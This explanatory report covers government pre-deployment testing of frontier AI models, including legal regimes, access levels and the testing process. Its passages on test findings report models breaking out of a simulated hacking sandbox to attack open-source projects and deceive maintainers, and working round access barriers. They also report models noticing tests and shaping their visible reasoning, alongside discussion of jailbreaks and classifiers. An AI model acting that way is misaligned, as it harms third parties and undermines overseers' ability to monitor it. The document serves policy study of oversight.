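# Government testing of AI models before release

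## What does it mean to let a government test an AI model before release?

Government testing of AI models before release means that a company lets government researchers examine a new model before the public can use it. The researchers try to find out whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, whether people can get round its protections, and how it behaves when its instructions leave room for choice. The company's permission is usually called *pre-deployment access*. In Britain and the United States, whose tests are the best documented, companies grant it by agreement and can refuse.

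Developers test their own models, often at great length, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) pointed out that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Government testing also gives companies a second opinion from people with no commercial stake and some warning of weaknesses before customers find them.

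Nobody gets a certificate from this testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government. It wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, that the science was too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

### The vocabulary of a test

Governments concentrate on *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced models of their time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. UK AISI has used the computing power needed to train a model as a rough guide to whether it qualifies, but admits that this could miss a dangerous one.

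Engineers save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Outside testers often work on a checkpoint because the final product does not exist yet. Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, examined a near-final checkpoint of Astra over three days.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. In one common format, the tester hides a string of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system and checks whether the model can break in and retrieve it. A *propensity test* measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test in which the company placed models in simulated workplaces where a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, blocked their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so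 in 19%. The two kinds of test can give very different results, because a model may be able to break into a server but never do it unasked.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic said it lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which it released only to a small number of selected organisations.

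Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are outside the model, and the most important of these is the *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. With Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on dangerous biology or hacking, and a slower model then checks them to determine what to block.

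A *jailbreak* is a way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to block, for instance by presenting a request for attack code as homework for a security course. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a system fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. OpenAI had four private firms red-team Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

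### One model, from notice to publication

Astra is a good model to follow through a government test because both OpenAI and UK AISI have published findings from the test. Much of the process is private, so the description of those parts has to come from UK AISI's general account of its methods.

Testing starts when the developer tells the government that a model is coming. In Britain, developers do this under voluntary arrangements made with each company. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to notify the government voluntarily and gives officials 30 days to examine the model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House settled the detailed framework that August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

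The two sides then have to agree on the scope of testing, including which risks the testers will examine and which version of the model they will use. UK AISI prepares unusually early. Before its staff touch a model, they write down the background, the method, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and they draft the report. They call this preregistration, and they do it mostly because a launch may be only days away. Recent incidents can also affect the scope. For Astra, UK AISI built a new test after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes one of those attacks, which happened in July 2026 during UK AISI's own testing. An agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a project's maintainer to accept malicious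 code.

The developer then gives UK AISI a connection to the model. UK AISI assigns code names to the company and the exercise, and limits the work to a named list of staff. The access developers give varies a good deal. It may include a version of the model with some or all safeguards removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

In 2024, UK AISI described an ideal testing sequence that starts with a few days of automated tests. If those find something worrying, testers spend one to two weeks examining the model by hand. If the concern grows, they spend several more weeks testing with outside experts.

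For Astra's new test, the researchers gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other AI models acting as the network. The researchers wanted to see whether Astra would stay inside the exercise or attack targets outside it. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases writing malicious code for an open-source project or making up identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In a separate test, UK AISI looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found none.

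The testers send the developer a private report, ideally early enough to act on before launch. The British trade association techUK (2024) explained when the programme was new that the testers keep much of their method confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

Any fixes are up to the developer. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which the institute's specialists look for holes in the safeguards and help the companies strengthen them. Developers can sometimes close such holes quickly. OpenAI ran its own searches before the Astra launch, found new jailbreaks that elicited help with attack code, and added protections against them. A tendency like the one in the hacking simulation is probably harder to fix just before release, because it comes from the model's training rather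 than a gap in a filter.

The company also decides whether to release the model. An internal safety group at OpenAI made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch of GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. A company can also decide against general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

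The last step is publishing a summary. OpenAI included UK AISI's main findings, with their limitations, in the system card on launch day. UK AISI published its own post more than three weeks later, on September 28, reporting that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in these simulations more often than previous OpenAI models (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*). The steps can overlap in practice; for example, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on Astra when OpenAI released it.

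### Who does the testing, and who can give orders

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

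The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, became involved more recently. Executive Order 14409 assigned it to lead a classified process for deciding which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires many public-facing AI services to undergo a security assessment and register before launch. Much of that assessment concerns whether a chatbot's answers stay within the state's limits on political content.

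The AI Office and the Chinese administration are regulators, unlike UK AISI and CAISI, which test models but cannot order a company to hand one over, change it or hold it back. The UK government wrote this into UK AISI's founding paper, which also rules out any responsibility for release decisions. The NSA, an intelligence agency, also depends on companies' consent under the executive order.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. British officials were reportedly concerned, but they had no power to require the test (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Access can also depend on another government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI and dropped that request only in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits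 Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain may yet change the arrangement. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

A government has more power than its testers. The US government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 by using an export-control directive, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted, and not any authority of CAISI's.

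### From Bletchley to the first American agreements

The practice began in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and leading developers agreed there that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was not binding and did not specify what a company would have to hand over. Britain set up its institute the same month.

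Accounts of the next six months differ. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In April, Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the institute their unreleased models. A month later, the institute confirmed that it had tested one frontier model before release, which it did not name, and described "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts can be true, since a promise with no deadline is compatible with a single test and continued discussions.

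Firmer arrangements followed in April 2024, when Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly. At a second summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies made commitments on identifying and managing their models' risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. In August the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering access to major new models before and after release. In November the British and US institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

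### Three open questions

Two years later, the Astra test shows that much is still unsettled, including what access involves. UK AISI had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing whether the model can evade monitoring systems while working through long tasks on its own.

Government testing can also reveal behavior that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat at a hacking problem by breaking into nearby infrastructure, and saw no attempts. UK AISI tested it in a different situation and saw dozens of attacks.

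The hardest question is how well any test predicts a model's behaviour outside it. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. UK AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, those 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

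## What legal authority do governments have to test a model?

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI allowed it to, and CAISI, its US counterpart, also needs developers' consent. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, although lawmakers designed this power mainly for models already on sale. Of the four jurisdictions, only China requires companies to satisfy officials before launching a public service.

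### A compulsory rule that the United States gave up

The United States once required companies to report on their own tests of AI models, but the rule never let officials run tests themselves. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order called *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies building the most powerful models. A company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and what its red-teaming had found on dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

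The legal force of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using the Act to compel reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

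The Biden order required developers to report their red-team findings to the federal government. It gave officials no right to access the model, so they had to accept a company's results more or less as given. No federal rule since then has required as much.

### CAISI's agreements

After the revocation, the agreements that companies had signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 were the main way to get access to unreleased American models. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST says the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

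The agreements cover joint research as well as testing before and after release. They also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Their participation matters because CAISI is a small office inside a standards agency, and much of the government's knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers is elsewhere. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for this kind of testing.

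CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations covers all work under the agreements, including tests of models already on the market. The count shows that CAISI has a working testing programme, but NIST did not publish how many of the evaluations involved unreleased models.

An agreement binds only the company that signs it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing results. Meta was one of the missing companies, and Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was publicly urging it in June 2026 to submit its models for review. OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. Officials probably appealed to Meta publicly because they could not order it to take part.

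### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump was supposed to sign an order on AI at an Oval Office event with technology executives on May 21, 2026. He cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). On June 2 he signed a later version without a ceremony as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

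Section 3 contains the rules on testing, and all of its commands are to officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days, until August 1, to carry them out in consultation with NIST and several White House advisers.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build and maintain a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify a number or describe the tasks, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore not know how close its model is to the threshold until the government tells it.

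The definition considers only hacking ability, so a model that could give expert help with a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, so the order does not replace them. The Congressional Research Service saw the order's narrower focus as part of a shift since the Biden order, away from whether AI systems follow human values and towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It also noted that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who has the resources to build the benchmark.

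**Designation (Section 3(a)).** The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. None of them has a veto, and the order provides no appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and others have criticised the NSA's role in both setting and applying the threshold.

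Designation identifies a model as one the government would like to see early, and perhaps to share with people who defend important computer systems, but it does not oblige the developer to do anything. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

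Under Section 3(b) of the order, the agencies must design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer could ask the government whether a model in development is likely to count as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections during this period, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse by insiders, and limits on the government's use of the company's intellectual property.

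Under the text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", not before its public release. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1. The government's window would open on September 1 at the earliest and end when the banks get the model. Officials could therefore see the model up to two months before the public. If the banks got it only a day before the public, officials could see it about a month before the public.

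Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The order does not specify how to count the days if a company has no partners and plans to release its model directly to the public.

Under Section 3(b), developers can also work with the government to choose which organisations get a covered model early. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The phrase "other trusted partners" suggests that the government regards itself as one of them. The order sets no criteria for the rest, so a utility or a foreign ally cannot tell from the text how to qualify.

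Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Some in Washington had been calling for an "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause as a rejection of that idea. But the centre also argues that a compulsory system would mainly need a government benchmark able to detect dangerous models, and that Trump's order provides a stronger basis for one than Biden's did. This seems right about measurement, but a licensing system would also need the legal power to block a model's release.

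Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence by this order. A president needs authority from Congress to impose one, and the order cites no statute that might give it. Biden's order, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting rule, and even that rule required only information.

A company can decline to take part without violating the order or facing a penalty under it. The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary participation could leave gaps if major developers stay out, and that the review might also fail if its criteria are too narrow or its time too short. A company that takes part can expect closer cooperation with security agencies, but also probing questions about its model's design, training data and red-team results.

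Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, so it does not stop the government from using other laws against a model, as it did with export controls in June. This is one reason the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the arrangement as voluntary in name only. The later discussion of stopping a release covers this dispute.

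### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order left most of the practical detail to the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Meta, which had been holding out in June, had therefore agreed by August.

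Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details, and everyone else has had to rely on leaks. The administration chose to keep the framework private. The order does not require the White House to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted, but does not classify it either. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, and outside observers had expected to see the rest.

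The framework was still private on September 10, when CBS News reported on the delay, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with another government.

The most detailed account of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

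This does not match the order very well. The order's only test is whether a model's hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold, and it does not distinguish between closed and open models. Perhaps the NSA's threshold defines the vaguer words in practice. If not, officials could treat a model as covered because of a biological risk that the order never mentions, or leave out a powerful hacking model because its developer plans to publish the weights. Someone would need to see the text to know.

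The exclusion of open models is the clearest departure. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release, which if anything makes testing it before release more valuable. According to Axios, the framework leaves these models out and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them once they are public. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have covered those anyway, since the companies would have had to volunteer. The exclusion affects American developers of open models more. Some of them would like to be able to submit a model because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

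A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would reportedly carry out a review, and officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the scheme.

Legally, the framework is closer to a standing offer than to a regulation. Federal agencies normally have to publish the rules that bind the public, and it is hard to see how the government could penalise a company for breaking terms it had never seen. Companies that took part in the discussions can follow the framework or decline to, but others cannot yet do either with confidence.

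### A White House accord and three state laws

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee everything and make sure problems get fixed.

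The four layers include no test by the government. The outside evaluator could be a private firm, and it would judge whether a company's controls work rather than measure what a new model can do. The accord also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

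State laws are binding, but they do not provide for government testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three states rely on developers' disclosures or auditors' findings and do not examine the models themselves.

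### Britain has access without a statute

Parliament has not passed a law that requires developers to notify UK AISI about a new model, give it access to the model or wait for its test results. The government's memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, both signed in 2025, describe plans for cooperation and are not legally binding.

A refusal therefore has no legal consequence, as Anthropic's decision over Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. UK AISI can still use the model as any customer can once it is on general sale. But it loses the chance to report a problem before launch, and probably also the special access that a cooperative developer might give, such as a version with reduced safeguards. If the developer releases a model only to selected organisations, the institute might not get even ordinary access.

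The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, ministers still described legislation as a possibility.

Developers that give governments access get free help with their safeguards and can mention the test when they publish a model. This gives them a reason to cooperate, though a weaker one when a launch is urgent or their own government objects.

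### The EU can demand access, but mostly after launch

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

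The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026.

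Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Commission can do, mostly through its AI Office:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, including the developer's own test results.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts, and the Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
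- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable power.

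It is less clear whether any of this applies to a model before launch. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which suggests the AI Office has to wait until then. But the duty to notify can arise while a model is still in training, and under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer's duties cover the model's whole life, starting with the main training run. The AI Office can therefore know about a model, and ask questions about it, well before the public knows of it.

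A demand by the EU's AI Office to test a model before release would be more open to challenge. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the office an investigative power, which it uses when it has a reason to look at a particular model. The Act does not require developers to submit every new model for testing or to get the office's approval before launch.

The closest thing to a pre-release test by outsiders is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as part of the risk assessment they complete before launch. A company can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly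 for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The evaluators can be private organisations, so a company can keep this commitment without giving any government access to the model. Signatories also have to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time it goes on the market. The office can follow up, but the company can launch the model without waiting for a response. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it remains subject to the Act and has to show its compliance in some other way.

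The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. An information request, discussions with the company and consultation of the board could easily take longer than that before an evaluation began. The EU has strong powers on paper, but it has a much shorter record of testing than the British and American institutes, which have no such powers.

### China requires a check before a public launch

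China's rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China.

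The provider first tests its own service or hires another firm to do so. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, on which the current national standard builds, the provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, so a provider cannot pass with a model that avoids every difficult subject.

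The provider submits its results, along with its question sets and information about its training data, to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials then test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they asked it large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and reviewed its training data. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months of adjustments. Successful applications go to the national administration for final review. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services.

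Companies that refuse testing cannot lawfully launch. If they launch anyway, the authorities can order them to correct the problem and suspend the service. The authorities also have the right to inspect services already running, and providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give technical help.

This makes China's system the most compulsory of the four, but unlike a British or American test, it covers what a chatbot will say to the public rather than whether a model can break into a network when given tools and several hours. A developer could also use a model with dangerous abilities inside the company without going through this process.

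### The regimes compared

| Regime | What companies must do | When | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Biden's order (2023, revoked January 2025) | Report red-team results to the Commerce Department; no government test | During development | Breach of a rule under the Defense Production Act |
| US, CAISI agreements | Give access, if they have signed | Before and after release | No announced penalty |
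| US, Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; they may offer covered frontier models for review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No penalty under the order |
| US states (California, New York, Illinois) | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents; in Illinois, also undergo independent audits from 2028 | Mostly on a continuing basis | State enforcement, including fines; no testing by the state |
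| UK, UK AISI | Nothing; access is voluntary | Before or after release | No legal consequence |
| EU, AI Act | Evaluate their own models; give the AI Office information and access on request | Own evaluation before launch; access mainly after it | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, Interim Measures | Pass a security assessment and register | Before a public launch | No lawful launch; officials can suspend the service |

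## What are government testers given, and for how long?

A developer that agrees to a government test decides how much access testers get, which version of the model they test, and when they have to stop. Access could range from the chat window that customers will use to every calculation inside the model. A finding that a model "could not" do something therefore means little until readers know what access the testers had. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can interpret an audit properly without this information.

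### Ordinary queries

With the most basic access, which researchers call *black-box* access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers but can't see its internal workings. This is often enough to show that a danger exists. For example, if a model breaks into a test server, testers know it has that ability without looking inside the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the model, because queries produce concrete evidence about the system being audited and work whatever its internal design. Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers cannot cover the vast range of possible requests and that the results depend on how well they draw out the model's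 abilities. Queries have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who make 400 attempts have about a 4% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04). A service with millions of users could produce it many times a day.

Developers can help by sharing *log-probabilities*, which record how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. Testers can add these up across a particular harmful answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and the model could express the same information in many other ways.

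### Versions with fewer safeguards

Testers who query the public version of a model may end up measuring its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged requests throughout the company's hacking tests. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Testers with only a customer's access to Fable 5.1 would have learned mostly about the older model. With the safeguards off, the same model that underlies Fable 5.1 wrote full working attacks on part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts.

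A reduced-safeguard version avoids this problem. The developer can switch off the classifiers around the model, which leaves its trained refusals in place, or supply a "helpful-only" copy that was never trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so Anthropic needed the helpful-only copy to measure this ability. That copy tried but fell well short of running a campaign by itself.

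NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but doesn't say which developers or how often. Anthropic says in its system cards that outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Ideally testers would have both, using the reduced-safeguard version to see what an attacker could gain if every protection failed and the normal one to see how much work it takes to get past the protections.

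### Written reasoning and classifier scores

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers interpret a failure. If a model gets a biology question wrong, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge or worked out the answer and withheld it. UK AISI could read Astra's reasoning, and so learned that the model often suspected it was in a simulation. The system card for Mythos 5 includes UK AISI's findings on how well people can monitor that model through its reasoning.

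However, the reasoning is not a complete record. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testers get different levels of access to the classifiers. They may only be able to switch them on and off, they may see the score a classifier gives each request, or they may get the classifier itself and test it separately from the model. Scores are particularly useful because testers can see whether rewording a failed request brought it closer to getting through, while ordinary users learn only that it failed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with information such as scores, design details and known weaknesses.

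Testers also need to know the classifiers' settings. A classifier blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company later changed the rules, and Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not. Results from testing the classifiers under one set of rules may not hold under another.

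CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them in June. Anthropic has since promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to any new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak.

### Access to the inside of the model

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more on new examples. A few hundred worked solutions to hacking problems, for instance, might bring out knowledge that instructions alone did not. Fine-tuning gives testers a better estimate of the most the model could do. It also lets them see what customers could do with the model if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, or what anyone could do if the model is open-weight. Charnock and colleagues found that developers had let outsiders fine-tune models, but none of their examples is a government test of an unreleased model.

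*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as the one that accompanies lying, and run it during a test. Anthropic used this kind of analysis on Mythos 5 and found that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Government testers who could see only the model's reasoning would miss those cases.

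With the *weights*, testers can do all of this themselves. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output, and use them to search for jailbreaks systematically. They could work without the developer watching if they ran the model on their own computers.

Companies have a reason not to share a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. As a compromise, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers send commands through a restricted connection or work at the company's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full access of this kind on a closed model as of January 2026. Testers already have full access to open-weight models.

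### The developer's own results

Some useful evidence is in the developer's files. At a minimum, the developer can confirm that its internal results do not contradict the testers' findings, as OpenAI did for METR, a private evaluator. But testers cannot check that confirmation without seeing the results. If they get the full reports and transcripts, they can see whether a model failed a task because the task was too hard or because the developer gave it poor instructions. They can also skip tests the developer has done well and look for gaps in its testing.

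Information about the training data helps in a similar way. Testers would interpret a low score in virology differently if they knew the developer had filtered out virology papers than if they knew it had left them in. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than a general description of its training data.

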